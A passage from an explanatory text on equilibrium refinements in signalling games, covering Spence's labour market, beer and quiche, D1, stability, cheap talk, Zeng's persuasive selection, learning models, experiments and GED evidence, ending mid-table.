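Any amount between 1 − p and 2(1 − p) could therefore benefit only the high type. With p = 0.4, the range is 0.6 to 1.2. A low type who chose 0.9 units would net at most 1.1, compared with 1.4 in the pool, so employers who see 0.9 units should conclude that the worker is a high type and pay 2. A high type would then net 1.55 by choosing 0.9 units, so the pooling equilibrium fails. The range exists whenever p is less than 1, so the criterion rejects pooling even when both types prefer it to separation, as they do with p = 0.9.

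If workers pool at a positive education level ê, both ends of the range rise by ê. Hybrid equilibria also fail. When low types divide between ê and no education, they net 1, so they could not benefit from any amount of education above 1. A high type would gain from any amount below 2 − ê if employers recognised her. With ê = 2/3, for example, she could get 1.1 units and net 1.45 instead of 4/3. In the hybrid where high types divide, any amount between 0.75 and 1.5 would likewise benefit a recognised high type but not a low type.

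In the separating equilibria, low types net 1, so again they could not gain from getting more than 1 unit of education. If high types are getting 1.8 units, one of them can get 1.2 instead, and employers should still recognise her as a high type. By the same argument, every threshold above 1 fails. A threshold of exactly 1 passes, because a low type could gain from getting less than 1 unit if employers took her for a high type, so employers can still suspect that a worker with less than 1 unit is a low type. The intuitive criterion leaves only the least-cost separating outcome. It also eliminates Spence's example in which employers require more education from women than from men.

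### Beer and quiche

Refinements don't always favour separation. In Cho and Kreps's best-known example, the sender is a man who is either surly, with probability 90%, or a wimp, with probability 10%. He chooses beer or quiche for breakfast while another man watches and decides whether to challenge him to a duel. The surly type prefers beer and the wimp prefers quiche. The preferred breakfast is worth 1 to the sender and avoiding a duel is worth 2. The receiver gains 1 if he makes the right choice, which is to duel a wimp and leave a surly man alone. The sender's payoffs are:

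| Type and breakfast | No duel | Duel |
|---|---|---|
| Wimp, quiche | 3 | 1 |
| Wimp, beer | 2 | 0 |
| Surly, beer | 3 | 1 |
| Surly, quiche | 2 | 0 |

The game has two pooling equilibria but no separating one. If only wimps ate quiche, the receiver would duel anyone who ate it, and a wimp would raise his payoff from 1 to 2 by drinking beer.

In one equilibrium of the beer-quiche game, both types of sender, the wimp and the surly man, have quiche. The receiver doesn't duel a quiche eater, because he expects nine out of ten senders to be surly. He would duel a beer drinker, believing him at least 50% likely to be a wimp. The intuitive criterion rejects this belief because the wimp already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, while the surly type gets 2 and could get 3. The receiver should therefore infer that a beer drinker is surly and not duel him. The surly type would then switch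 to beer, so this equilibrium fails the criterion.

In the other equilibrium, both types have beer, and the receiver would duel anyone who ate quiche. It passes the test because only the wimp could gain from switching to quiche, so the receiver should take a quiche eater for a wimp and duel him. The wimp would then get 1 from quiche instead of 2 from beer.

Wolitzky gives another argument for the same prediction, from work by Tommaso Denti. The receiver has to pay a little to find out what the sender had for breakfast, and less informative observation costs less. Suppose surly men sometimes ate quiche. They would do so only if beer were more likely to lead to a duel. A receiver would not pay to detect something that never happens, so some duels would have to take place in equilibrium. Wimps like quiche more than surly men do, so they would all eat it. A man in a duel would then be at least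 as likely to be surly as the average man, and the receiver would be wrong to fight him. Surly men must therefore always drink beer. As the cost of observation falls towards zero, almost all wimps drink beer as well.

### Divinity and D1

The intuitive criterion rules out only types that could not gain from deviating. Often both types could gain, but one would do so under a much wider range of responses. Banks and Sobel (1986), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, illustrate this with a lawsuit. The defendant knows whether he was negligent, and the plaintiff thinks the chance is one half. The defendant offers to settle for 3 or for 5. If the plaintiff refuses, they go to trial, which costs the defendant 6, plus 5 paid to the plaintiff if he was negligent.

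In one equilibrium, both types offer 5 and the plaintiff would refuse 3. Refusing 3 makes sense if she thinks a defendant who offers it is at least 60% likely to be negligent, since a trial would then bring her 3 or more on average. The intuitive criterion doesn't eliminate this equilibrium, because both types would rather pay 3 than 5 and so she can't rule out either type when she sees an offer of 3.

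Suppose the defendant expects the plaintiff to accept an offer of 3 with probability r. If he was not negligent, he expects to lose 6 − 3r, which is less than 5 if r > 1/3. If he was negligent, he expects to lose 11 − 8r, which is less than 5 only if r > 3/4. The negligent defendant expects to lose more at trial, so whenever he would risk the low offer, a defendant who was not negligent would too. The plaintiff therefore has no good reason to treat a low offer as evidence of negligence.

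Banks and Sobel's concept of divinity puts this into a rule about beliefs. For each response that the receiver might make to an unsent signal, assume that a type sends it for certain if it would gain, does not send it if it would lose, and may do either if it is indifferent. Weight the types by their prior probabilities and apply Bayes' rule. In the lawsuit, the plaintiff's belief that the defendant was not negligent can then take these values:

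- 1, if r is between 1/3 and 3/4, because only this type makes the low offer.
- Anything from the prior to 1, if r is exactly 3/4, because the negligent type is indifferent.
- The prior, if r is above 3/4, because both types make the low offer.

So a low offer can never make the plaintiff more suspicious than she already was. If her prior is one half, she should accept the offer, and the equilibrium fails. In a general game, the receiver may also hold a mixture of these beliefs, and the modeller repeats the procedure using only the responses that are optimal under the remaining beliefs. An equilibrium is divine if beliefs that survive every round can support it.

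Divinity depends on the prior. If 70% of defendants were negligent, the plaintiff could keep her prior after a low offer and refuse it, so the equilibrium would be divine. Universal divinity requires beliefs that would be admissible under every prior. In the lawsuit, the only such belief is that the low offer came from a defendant who was not negligent, so the equilibrium fails this test whatever the proportion of negligent defendants.

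The version that economists use most, called D1, compares the sets of responses directly. For an unsent signal s, let D(t) be the receiver's best responses, including randomised ones, that would make type t strictly better off than in equilibrium, and let D⁰(t) be those that would leave it exactly as well off. D1 strikes out type t if there is another type t′ such that

D(t) ∪ D⁰(t) ⊂ D(t′).

Type t fails the test if every response that would make t willing to send s would make type t′ strictly prefer to send it. The negligent defendant fails because he needs an acceptance probability of at least 3/4, while anything above 1/3 is enough for the other type.

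The comparison assumes that both types of defendant expect the same response. Sobel, Stole and Zapater (1990), in *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability in Signaling Games*, show that this assumption matters. They replace the equilibrium with a sure payment of the same value, so that the sender either takes the payment or tries an unsent signal. They then repeatedly delete strategies that no reasonable expectation would justify. If each type may have its own expectation about the receiver, this procedure is equivalent to an iterated form of the intuitive criterion, in which the modeller rules out more types after narrowing the receiver's responses. If all types must share an expectation, the procedure deletes more and is closely related to divinity. In the lawsuit, a negligent defendant might expect the plaintiff to accept a low offer while one who was not negligent expected a rejection, and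 then a low offer could indicate negligence.

### Three types of worker

The intuitive criterion is strong enough in the worker example because there are only two types. Suppose instead that workers have productivity 1, 2 or 3 in equal numbers, and education still costs e/θ. In one equilibrium, types 1 and 2 get no education and earn 1.5, while type 3 gets 3 units of education, earns 3 and nets 2. Three units is exactly enough to deter type 2, who would net 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 by copying.

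Type 2 could try to distinguish herself from type 1 by getting 0.7 units, at a cost of 0.35, in the hope of a wage of 2. But under the intuitive criterion, employers can rule out type 1 only if she would not gain even under the most favourable belief, which would lead them to pay 3. Type 1 would gain from getting 0.7 units at that wage, so employers can't rule her out, and they may pay anyone with 0.7 units a wage of 1. For employers to rule out type 1, type 2 would need at least 1.5 units. These would cost her 0.75, and she could count on a wage of only 2, so she would net at most 1.25. The equilibrium therefore passes the test, and repeating the test doesn't eliminate it, because no further types can be ruled out.

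D1 compares the lowest wages that would tempt each type to get 0.7 units:

| Type | Nets in equilibrium | Cost of 0.7 units | Lowest tempting wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.23 | 2.23 |

Any wage that would tempt type 1 or type 3 to deviate would also tempt type 2, so D1 rules out both as the source of the deviation. Employers therefore believe the deviator is type 2 and pay 2. Type 2 then nets 1.65, more than the 1.5 it gets in the pool, so the pooling equilibrium fails D1. Only the least-cost separating outcome survives, in which types 1, 2 and 3 acquire 0, 1 and 3 units. Type 2 doesn't keep the gain from deviating, because its payoff in this outcome is 1.5, the same as in the pool. Type 3's payoff also stays the same, at 2, while type 1 loses 0.5.

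Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, reach the same result with a more direct argument. They call an equilibrium vulnerable if, for some unexpected signal, there is a set of types such that exactly those types gain by sending it, whatever the receiver believes about which of them sent it. Here the set contains only type 2. If employers take a worker with 0.7 units for type 2 and pay her 2, type 1 would net 1.3 by getting 0.7 units and type 3 would net 1.77, both less than they net already. Employers who interpret 0.7 units this way would therefore be right. Eső and Schummer prove that in monotonic signalling games, a class that includes the worker example, only the least-cost separating outcome is not vulnerable.

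D1 can also be too weak to remove an odd equilibrium. Wolitzky gives the example of a firm that privately knows its quality and decides whether to hire a worker, who then chooses how hard to work. The worker wants to match her effort to the firm's quality. A firm that doesn't hire gets 0, and one that does gets the following:

| Firm's quality | Hard work | Moderate work | Little work |
|---|---|---|---|
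| High | 16 | 1 | −2 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Low | 4 | 1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium, no firm hires, because the worker would believe that any firm that hired her was low-quality and would do little work. Suppose instead that she would work hard with probability 1/5 and otherwise do little. The low-quality firm would then break even from hiring, the high-quality firm would gain 1.6, and the medium-quality firm would lose 1.6. If she were equally likely to do moderate or little work, the low-quality firm would again break even, but the medium-quality firm would gain and the high-quality firm would lose. No single type gains in every case where the low-quality firm is willing to hire, so D1 does not rule out the worker's belief that a firm that hires is low-quality.

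Universal divinity, as stated in Cho and Sobel's *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* (1990), rules out a type if every response that makes it willing to deviate would benefit some other type, which need not be the same type for each response. If the worker believes that only high- and medium-quality firms hire, she will do at least moderate work, so every firm will want to hire. Cho and Sobel prove that universal divinity and D1 are equivalent when all sender types rank the receiver's responses, including randomised ones, in the same order. The three firms don't meet this condition, because they agree on the order of the effort levels but not on the gambles between them. In the worker example, workers all want higher wages and employers never randomise, so the two tests are equivalent.

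### When only one outcome survives

Cho and Sobel also give conditions under which D1 selects a single outcome. In their theorem there are finitely many types, the sender picks a signal from an interval with a highest possible value, and the receiver picks an action from an interval. The other assumptions are:

- Payoffs vary continuously with the signal and the action.
- Every type prefers higher actions.
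- The receiver always has one best action, which rises as the sender's type becomes more likely to be high.
- Single crossing holds.
- If the receiver knew the sender's type, the sender's payoff would have a single peak as the signal increased.

Suppose two types share a signal below the maximum, and the higher type considers sending a slightly larger one. Because of single crossing, any response that would make a lower type willing to do this would make the higher type strictly prefer to, so D1 requires the receiver to believe that the sender is at least as good as the higher type. The response then improves by a definite amount, however small the increase in the signal, so the higher type would deviate. Pooling is therefore possible only at the maximum. The lowest type chooses its favourite signal, given that the receiver will identify it. Each higher type in turn chooses the best signal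 that lower types won't copy, until some type would rather join all the higher ones at the maximum.

If the highest signal is costly enough to deter every type but the top one, nobody pools, and the result is the least-cost separating outcome. With two types and a high-type share of p = 0.4, capping education at 0.8 units makes separation impossible. All high types and a sixth of low types then get 0.8 units, so a worker with that much education is a high type with probability 0.8, and low types are indifferent between getting it and getting no education. If the cap is 0.3, everyone gets 0.3 units.

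The intuitive criterion would also accept a pool at zero under the limit of 0.3 units, because it takes at least 0.6 units to rule out a low type. D1 rejects that pool. A low type would need a wage of 1.5 to acquire 0.1 units, while a high type would need only 1.45, so employers must attribute 0.1 units to the high type. D1 rejects pools at 0.1 units and at every other level below the limit for the same reason.

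The result also depends on continuous choices. Suppose workers can get either 1.5 units of education or none. With p = 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which they all choose none, because a high type nets 1.4 without education and only 1.25 if she gets it and employers recognise her. There is another in which all high types get the education, and a third in which half of them do. All three equilibria pass D1, and Cho and Sobel have an example with the same structure. Where single crossing fails, D1 need not favour separation. Cho and Sobel mention a version of the game in which an established firm sets its output to deter a rival. The only equilibrium that passes D1 there is a pooling one, which the firm prefers to every separating equilibrium.

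### Strategic stability

Each of these tests depends on an account of what a surprised receiver should believe. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had meanwhile proposed a more general requirement, strategic stability, that does not mention beliefs. Like sequential equilibrium, it assumes that players make small mistakes, but the modeller cannot choose which ones. A set of equilibria is stable if the game still has an equilibrium close to the set under every sufficiently small pattern of mistakes, and no smaller set within it has this property.

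The pool at zero shows why this is so demanding. Let p = 0.4 and suppose that education comes in a large but finite number of amounts, one of which is 0.9 units. We can choose the mistakes so that nearly all the workers who get 0.9 units by accident are high types. Employers then pay almost 2 for 0.9 units, and high types start getting them on purpose. To stop this and keep the equilibrium near the pool, the wage for 0.9 units would have to fall to 1.85 or less, which requires more low types among the workers who get them. But low types would not get 0.9 units deliberately even for a wage of 2, so no equilibrium of the game with these mistakes is close to the pool. This argument rules out the pool for the same reason as the intuitive criterion does, which is that low types have nothing to gain from getting 0.9 units.

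Cho and Kreps, and independently Banks and Sobel, showed that an equilibrium of a finite signalling game that fails their tests is not stable, except perhaps when payoffs coincide in special ways. Kohlberg and Mertens had proved that stable equilibria exist, so the tests cannot reject every equilibrium of such a game. Cho and Sobel proved that in games where all types rank the receiver's responses in the same order, an outcome passes D1 if and only if it is stable, with the same exception. Kreps and Sobel caution that these theorems apply only "in spirit" to games with infinitely many signals, such as the standard worker example.

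Outside that class of games, stability is stronger. Banks and Sobel give an example of an equilibrium that is universally divine but not stable, and are not convinced that stability's further restrictions are plausible. Cho and Sobel find D1 easier to understand than full stability. Both pairs use stability mainly to guarantee that simpler tests of beliefs have a common foundation.

### Why cheap talk escapes

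None of these tests reduces the number of equilibria when messages are free. Crawford and Sobel's example, where the sender's number lies between 0 and 1 and the sender wants an action 1/20 too high, has three equilibria (babbling, one with two intervals and one with three), and all of them survive. In the babbling equilibrium, the receiver ignores messages and always chooses 1/2. If the sender tries a new message, the receiver can respond with 1/2 again, which leaves every type as well off as before. No type is certain to lose by sending the message, so the intuitive criterion can't rule out any type as its sender. D1 can't either, because a response of 1/2 makes every type indifferent to sending it. In the equilibria with several intervals, the receiver can likewise treat a new message as a synonym for an old one.

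The refinements compare what a signal would cost different types, but free messages cost every type the same. Adding a cost may not narrow down the equilibria much either. In Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2005), the sender can both talk and publicly destroy money, and the D1 refinement is still relatively ineffective.

Joseph Farrell proposed a different test for cheap talk, which relies on the ordinary meaning of words. An unexpected statement that the sender's number belongs to a certain set is credible if exactly the types in that set gain when the receiver believes it. This test does reject babbling. If the receiver believes the statement "my number is above 0.6", he chooses 0.8, and the senders who prefer this to 1/2 are exactly those with numbers above 0.6. But the most informative equilibrium also fails, because senders with numbers above about 0.76 can credibly set themselves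 apart from the rest of the top interval. The equilibrium with two intervals fails too, so no equilibrium passes the test. Kreps and Sobel note that this can happen in Crawford and Sobel's model, whereas a finite game with costly signals always has an equilibrium that passes the intuitive criterion.

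## Are the refinements' selections believable?

The intuitive criterion selects the least-cost separating outcome in the worker example for every value of p. If 99 of 100 workers are high types, they spend 49.5 in total on education to distinguish themselves from the one low type. Each nets 1.5, instead of the 1.99 that everyone would earn if nobody got an education. If all 100 were high types, employers would pay everyone 2 and nobody would need an education. It is hard to believe that one low type in a hundred workers, or in a million, makes so much difference.

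Part of the problem may be the assumption that employers observe education exactly. Jeitschko and Normann (2009), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, add random noise to the signal and get a single equilibrium, in which the types still separate but the amount of signalling depends on the prior. If noise can turn any choice into any observation, Bayes' rule determines the receiver's beliefs after every observation, so there are no off-path beliefs to specify.

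### Stiglitz's objection

The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected to the reasoning behind the criterion, and Cho and Kreps reported his objection in their own paper. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, works through the objection with the same two types of worker. The starting point is the pool at zero with p = 0.99.

1. One worker gets 0.015 units of education. Even at a wage of 2, a low type would net only 1.985 this way, less than the 1.99 she already has. A high type would net 1.9925. Employers therefore take the worker for a high type and pay 2. The intuitive criterion stops here and rejects the pool.
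2. Every high type can reason like this, so all of them get 0.015 units. Employers now infer that anyone without education is a low type, and pay her 1.
3. The low type is no longer giving up 1.99 if she copies the others. She is giving up 1, so she copies them.
4. Everyone now has 0.015 units, employers pay 1.99 for it, and a high type nets 1.9825. She would have done better to stay in the pool.

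The weak point is the 1.99 in the first step. Like D1, the criterion compares a deviation with the payoffs of the equilibrium being tested, although those payoffs would change if the deviation became common. Sobel and colleagues make the assumption of fixed payoffs explicit by replacing the equilibrium with a sure payment, so that nothing the high types do can reduce what the low type gets by not deviating. Eső and Schummer distrust rules that dictate exactly what a receiver must believe after an unexpected signal, and their test doesn't use them. But it still relies on the payoffs of the equilibrium being tested, so Stiglitz's objection also applies to their case for the least-cost outcome.

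The criterion has a reasonable defence. An equilibrium is supposed to withstand a deviation by a single worker, and one among thousands has no effect on the pooled wage. If she alone gets 0.015 units, low types have no reason to follow her, and employers are right about her. Stiglitz's sequence requires everyone to treat her choice as a general practice. So the disagreement is about whether an unexpected signal is an isolated event or the start of a new pattern, and the standard game doesn't specify which.

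### Tests that no equilibrium passes

Farrell's test for cheap talk, which asks whether exactly the types named in an unexpected statement would gain if the receiver believed it, has the same weakness. Farrell called such statements neologisms, and an equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism upsets it. In one of his examples, which Zeng retells, the sender is one of two types. The receiver has an action suited to each type and a compromise for when he can't tell them apart. The sender's payoffs are:

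| Receiver's action | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to type 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Suited to type 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0 | 2 |

In the babbling equilibrium the receiver compromises. Suppose the sender announces "I am type 1" and the receiver believes it. Type 1's payoff would rise from 0 to 2, while type 2's would fall from 2 to 1. The statement is therefore credible, and babbling fails the refinement even though it is the game's only equilibrium. But if type 1 always identified itself, silence would identify type 2, who would then get 0 and would rather claim to be type 1 and get 1. The statement was credible because type 2 could get 2 by staying silent, but type 2 gets that payoff only if type 1 stays silent too.

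Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry proposed a similar test for costly signals in 1986. In their test, the receiver looks for a set of types that would gain from the deviation if he believed it came from that set, with each type weighted by its prior probability. In the worker example, no equilibrium passes if p is above 1/2. Let p = 0.9. Pooling at zero fails, as usual, because a high type can set herself apart. The least-cost separating outcome fails because both types would gain from getting 0.1 units if employers believed that both were doing so and paid 1.9.

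Tests of this kind do catch some equilibria that the standard ones miss. Eső and Schummer give the example of an employee who is equally likely to be good or bad with numbers, and who can get an MBA. Without one, she and her employer each get 2. If she gets one, the employer can do three things:

- keep her in her job with a raise, which gives each of them 3;
- make her chief financial officer, which gives each of them 5 if she is good with numbers and nothing if she isn't;
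- make her head of human resources, which gives her at most 1, and benefits the employer only if she is bad with numbers.

The standard tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. For example, in one equilibrium nobody gets an MBA because employees fear it would get them assigned to human resources. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, D1 and even strategic stability, although both types of employee and the employer would prefer the outcome with an MBA and a raise. An employee who is good with numbers could break the equilibrium by getting the degree, since only her type would gain if the employer took it as a claim to be good with numbers.

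### Undefeated equilibrium

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, argue that the logical foundations of some refinements are problematic, and propose a test that compares whole equilibria.

1. Take an equilibrium and a signal that no type sends in it.
2. Find another equilibrium in which some types do send that signal.
3. Check that all of those types do at least as well in the second equilibrium as in the first, and that at least one does better. If so, the receiver should attribute the signal to them, weighting them by their prior probabilities. (Types that are indifferent may get less weight.)
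4. If the first equilibrium relies on a different belief, the second defeats it.

An equilibrium is undefeated if no other equilibrium defeats it. Both sets of payoffs in step 3 come from complete equilibria, in which everyone has already adjusted to everyone else, so Stiglitz's sequence can't undo them.

In the worker example with p = 0.9, the pool at 0.1 units defeats the least-cost separating outcome. Low types net 1.8 in that pool instead of 1, and high types net 1.85 instead of 1.5. Employers who see 0.1 units should therefore pay 1.9, but separation is an equilibrium only if they would pay at most 1.1. The pool at zero, where everyone nets 1.9, then defeats the pool at 0.1. Nothing defeats the pool at zero, because no other equilibrium gives high types as much. With p = 0.4, high types net 1.5 by separating and at most 1.4 by pooling, so separation defeats the pool. The result changes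 where 1 + p = 1.5, or p = 1/2. Above that value, high types would also welcome a ban on signalling.

High types determine the outcome in both cases. When p = 0.4, a ban would still raise the workers' total payoff, but the test selects separation anyway. The prediction also still jumps, now at p = 1/2. As p rises past that point, education drops from 1 unit for every high type to none for anyone, and the low type's wage rises from 1 to 1.5. This jump is easier to accept than one at p = 1, because high types are indifferent between the two outcomes at p = 1/2.

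### Persuasive selection

With more than two types, several equilibria may be undefeated. Suppose 35% of workers have productivity 1, 20% have productivity 2 and 45% have productivity 3. In one equilibrium, nobody gets an education and everyone earns 2.1. In another, type 1 gets no education, while types 2 and 3 both get about 1.69 units of education and earn 2.69, which leaves them with 1.85 and 2.13 after the cost of education. Type 2 prefers the first equilibrium and type 3 prefers the second, so neither equilibrium defeats the other.

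Zeng proposes breaking such ties by asking what type 2 would do after type 3 had left. If type 3 switches to 1.69 units, employers know that the remaining uneducated workers are types 1 and 2, and pay them 1.36. Type 2 was content with 2.1, but she prefers 1.85 to 1.36, so she follows. Test certificates unravel in the same way, because nobody wants to stay in a group that the best have left. Zeng calls equilibrium A more persuasive than equilibrium B if some signal can draw away from B, in this way, every type that sends it in A. Under conditions close to those of Cho and Sobel's theorem, and barring coincidences in the prior, exactly one outcome is more persuasive than all others, and it is the one the highest type likes best, with ties broken by the next highest type.

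The table compares the tests in four games. The third is the market in which workers can get only 1.5 units of education or none.

| Game | Intuitive criterion and D1 | Grossman and Perry | Undefeated | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of worker, p above 1/2 | Least-cost separation | None | Pool at zero | Pool at zero |
| Three types of worker, as above | Least-cost separation (D1 only) | None | Pool at zero; types 2 and 3 together | Types 2 and 3 together |
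| 1.5 units or none, p = 0.4 | All three equilibria | All three | All three | Pool at zero |
| Beer and quiche | Beer | Beer | Both | Beer |

Zeng's test is the only one that always gives a single answer in this setting, but it doesn't do so in every game. Suppose two equally likely types can each get 0.1 from a safe signal, or 1 from a risky signal if the receiver guesses their type correctly. In one equilibrium only type 1 takes the risk, in another only type 2 does, and each of these is more persuasive than the other. Zeng suggests that the players may then settle for the pooling equilibrium in which both types play safe, which is the *least* persuasive one. This is an awkward recommendation for a theory of persuasiveness, and Zeng leaves open whether it holds more generally. The test also fails to single out the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk.

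### What receivers could learn

The tests so far all concern what a receiver should conclude from an unexpected signal. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, study what the receiver would have had a chance to observe. In their model, senders and receivers live for many periods and are matched at random in each. A sender sees only the response to the signal she sends, so she can learn how receivers respond to another signal only by trying it. Patient senders try every signal that they think might be a real improvement, so signals that are off the path in the standard game are sent in this one, but rarely. These experiments take up a vanishing share of a sender's life as lifetimes grow, but long-lived receivers still see enough of them to learn which types of sender make them.

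Learning restricts beliefs about rare signals in two ways.

- Suppose that whenever a signal is at least as good as any other for type A, it is strictly the best for type B. Type B then experiments with it at least as often, so a receiver who sees the signal should not lower the odds of B relative to A.
- Once senders know what their usual signal brings, a type that could not do better with another signal, under any response that makes sense for the receiver, has no reason to go on trying it. The receiver should give that type no weight.

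The first restriction resembles divinity and the second resembles the intuitive criterion. Fudenberg and He prove, under some technical conditions, that any outcome of patient learning must satisfy both restrictions, and that every equilibrium satisfying a stronger version of them can arise from such learning. The set of divine equilibria lies between the set that meets the necessary conditions and the set that meets the stronger ones. D1 goes further than the necessary conditions by ruling out a type entirely when another type is keener to deviate.

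This bears on Stiglitz's objection. Suppose workers can get 0.9 units of education or none, wages come in finitely many steps, and p = 0.4. Low types who have learned that uneducated workers earn 1.4 won't try 0.9 units, which would net them at most 1.1, but high types will. Employers learn that the few educated applicants are high types and pay them 2, so the pool breaks up. The experimenters are too few to move the wage in the pool, so it is legitimate to take that wage as given. Low types may start copying the high types, but only after the high types have left the pool.

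The model suits a firm that advertises every season better than it suits a worker who chooses her schooling once. Results also depend on what senders know. In an earlier paper, Fudenberg and He assumed that senders did not know receivers' payoffs, so some experimented in the hope of responses that no receiver would ever give. Senders who know the payoffs don't run those experiments. This narrows the possible outcomes in some games and widens them in others, because receivers learn nothing about a signal that nobody tries.

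Other models of learning favour other outcomes. Zeng cites a 1997 paper by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson on a two-type Spence market. When high types prefer pooling, the best pool is always among the outcomes to which their learning process keeps returning, but the least-cost separating outcome may not be. Daniel Clark and Fudenberg (2021) add cheap talk to the game, so that senders can actually make the speech that Cho and Kreps only imagined. Zeng points out that talk can also create outcomes that the original game doesn't have. In the game with the risky signal, both types could say who they were, take the risk and get a payoff of 1.

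Simple learning algorithms give the refinements less support. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, study programs that repeatedly shift each player's probabilities towards choices with higher current payoffs. They prove that two standard methods converge to a strict equilibrium from any nearby starting point if that equilibrium uses every signal. In a strict equilibrium, each player would lose by changing strategy. They also ran four algorithms 50 times each on small games. In a Spence-style game with both a pooling and a separating equilibrium, every run reached one or the other, depending on the starting point. The runs did not tend towards the equilibrium that the intuitive criterion selects. In a game whose only equilibrium is a hybrid, three of the four algorithms never converged. The fourth, an "optimistic" method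 that uses a prediction of the next change, reached the equilibrium every time.

### In the laboratory

Jeffrey Banks, who had helped to devise divinity, also helped to test the refinements on people. *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (Banks, Camerer and Porter, 1990) reports 13 sessions with students at three universities and technical staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Six people at a time played in anonymous pairs, which the experimenters reshuffled every round. The computer told each sender which of two equally likely types she was, she chose one of three messages, and the receiver then chose one of three actions. Most games lasted ten rounds, and subjects earned about $20 on average.

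Six of the games had two pooling equilibria, only one of which passed a particular test, and a third message that was used in neither equilibrium. The table gives the outcomes in rounds 6 to 10. The fifth test, "never a weak best response", is slightly stronger than universal divinity. It rules out a type as the sender of a message if, whenever that type is indifferent about sending it, some other type would strictly gain by sending it.

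| Test that only one equilibrium passes | That equilibrium | The other equilibrium | Neither | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 73% | 22% | 5% | 60 |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% | 90 |
| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% | 60 |
| Universal divinity | 37% | 32% | 31% | 75 |
| Never a weak best response | 20% | 43% | 37% | 60 |
| Strategic stability | 56% | 6% | 38% | 150 |

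Because the tests are nested, the more refined equilibrium in every row is also the stable one, so the results don't show that people reason as far as divinity and no further. Subjects played the more refined equilibrium about 70% of the time in the first two games but only a third of the time in the next three. Both equilibria in the divinity game pass the intuitive criterion, yet together they account for only 53% of plays. How well a refinement predicts play therefore depends heavily on the game. When the experimenters extended the intuitive-criterion game to 20 rounds, every play in the second half matched the criterion, but play in the universal-divinity game showed no similar shift.

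Most of the failures came from the senders. Receivers usually responded well, but senders tended to choose the message from whichever equilibrium was better for their own type. In the later rounds of the intuitive-criterion game, 90% of one type sent the predicted message but only 50% of the other type did, so the types partly separated even though both equilibria required them to pool.

This habit can teach receivers the "wrong" beliefs. Suppose that in the first few rounds of a beer-quiche game, the payoffs happen to tempt mostly wimps to drink beer. Receivers learn to duel beer drinkers, so everyone switches to quiche. Receivers have then learned from experience that beer drinkers are probably wimps, a belief the intuitive criterion rules out as unreasonable. In a 1992 paper, Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested the criterion with games modelled on Spence's labour market and found that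 its success depended on payoff details that should not have mattered. In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (1993), they varied the payoffs without changing which equilibria existed or which passed the tests. Play adjusted differently, and the less refined equilibrium could become the more common one. According to *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games*, Brandts and Holt's account of how beliefs form predicts the direction in which players switch strategies but not how fast.

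The criterion does particularly badly where Stiglitz's objection is strongest. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* describes markets in which firms could burn money to impress investors. The intuitive criterion often predicted poorly when another equilibrium was better for everyone. The outcome depended on how much a valuable firm could earn by breaking away and revealing its type. In the worker example, a high type who leaves the pool at zero can gain at most (1 − p)/2, which is 0.3 when p = 0.4 but only 0.005 when p = 0.99. The intuitive criterion rejects both pools, although a real worker might not bother to leave the second.

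Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, compared how well the intuitive criterion and undefeated equilibrium predict subjects' choices. A firm knows whether the demand it faces is big or small, and decides how many stores to open. An investor sees the number of stores and tries to value the firm as accurately as possible. Like the worker example, the game has two types, one costly signal and single crossing. Undefeated equilibrium predicted the choices better, and its advantage was larger among subjects who said they understood the game well. Firms that followed it also received higher payoffs from investors. The design may have favoured pooling somewhat, because the investor had only three valuations to choose from, and one was exactly the average value that would be justified if both types pooled.

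## What does hiring show about costly signals?

Suppose that education, unlike in the worker example, teaches workers something, so that a worker with one unit of it produces 2 and a worker without it produces 1. Employers would pay the same wages as in a separating equilibrium, but they would do so because education made workers more productive, not because it revealed which workers already were. This explanation, called human capital theory, is the main rival to signalling as an account of why educated people earn more.

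*Signaling and Screening* (2009), a set of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, shows that most of the obvious ways to distinguish human capital theory from signalling theory fail. Both theories predict that educated workers are more productive, that they earn more, and that people study before they start work. Even sending a random half of a group of equally able people to college would not show which theory is right. Both predict that the graduates would earn more, human capital theory because they had learned something, and signalling theory because employers would assume they were the sort of people who usually go to college.

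A cleaner test would be to give diplomas to a random half of a group with the same skills and schooling. The diploma can't raise anyone's output, so any extra pay must come from employers' beliefs. The test also needs employers who can't easily judge skill in some other way. If they can, they will ignore the diploma, and we would learn little from the result about markets where employers know less.

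### Same scores, different credentials

American high school dropouts can earn a substitute for a diploma, the General Educational Development credential (GED), by passing five tests. Each state may set its own pass mark, and the differences between states have come close to assigning the credential by lottery. In 1990, a candidate who averaged at least 45 and whose lowest score was between 35 and 39 got a GED in many states, but not in New York or Florida, which required at least 40 on every test.

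Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, compared people with the same scores on either side of this divide. The candidates were 16 to 21 when they took the tests in 1990, and their 1995 earnings came from Social Security records. The table gives average earnings for white candidates.

| Test scores | States with the lower pass mark | New York and Florida | Difference |
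|---|---|---|---|
| Enough only for the lower pass mark | $9,628 | $7,849 | $1,779 |
| Enough for either pass mark | $9,981 | $9,676 | $305 |

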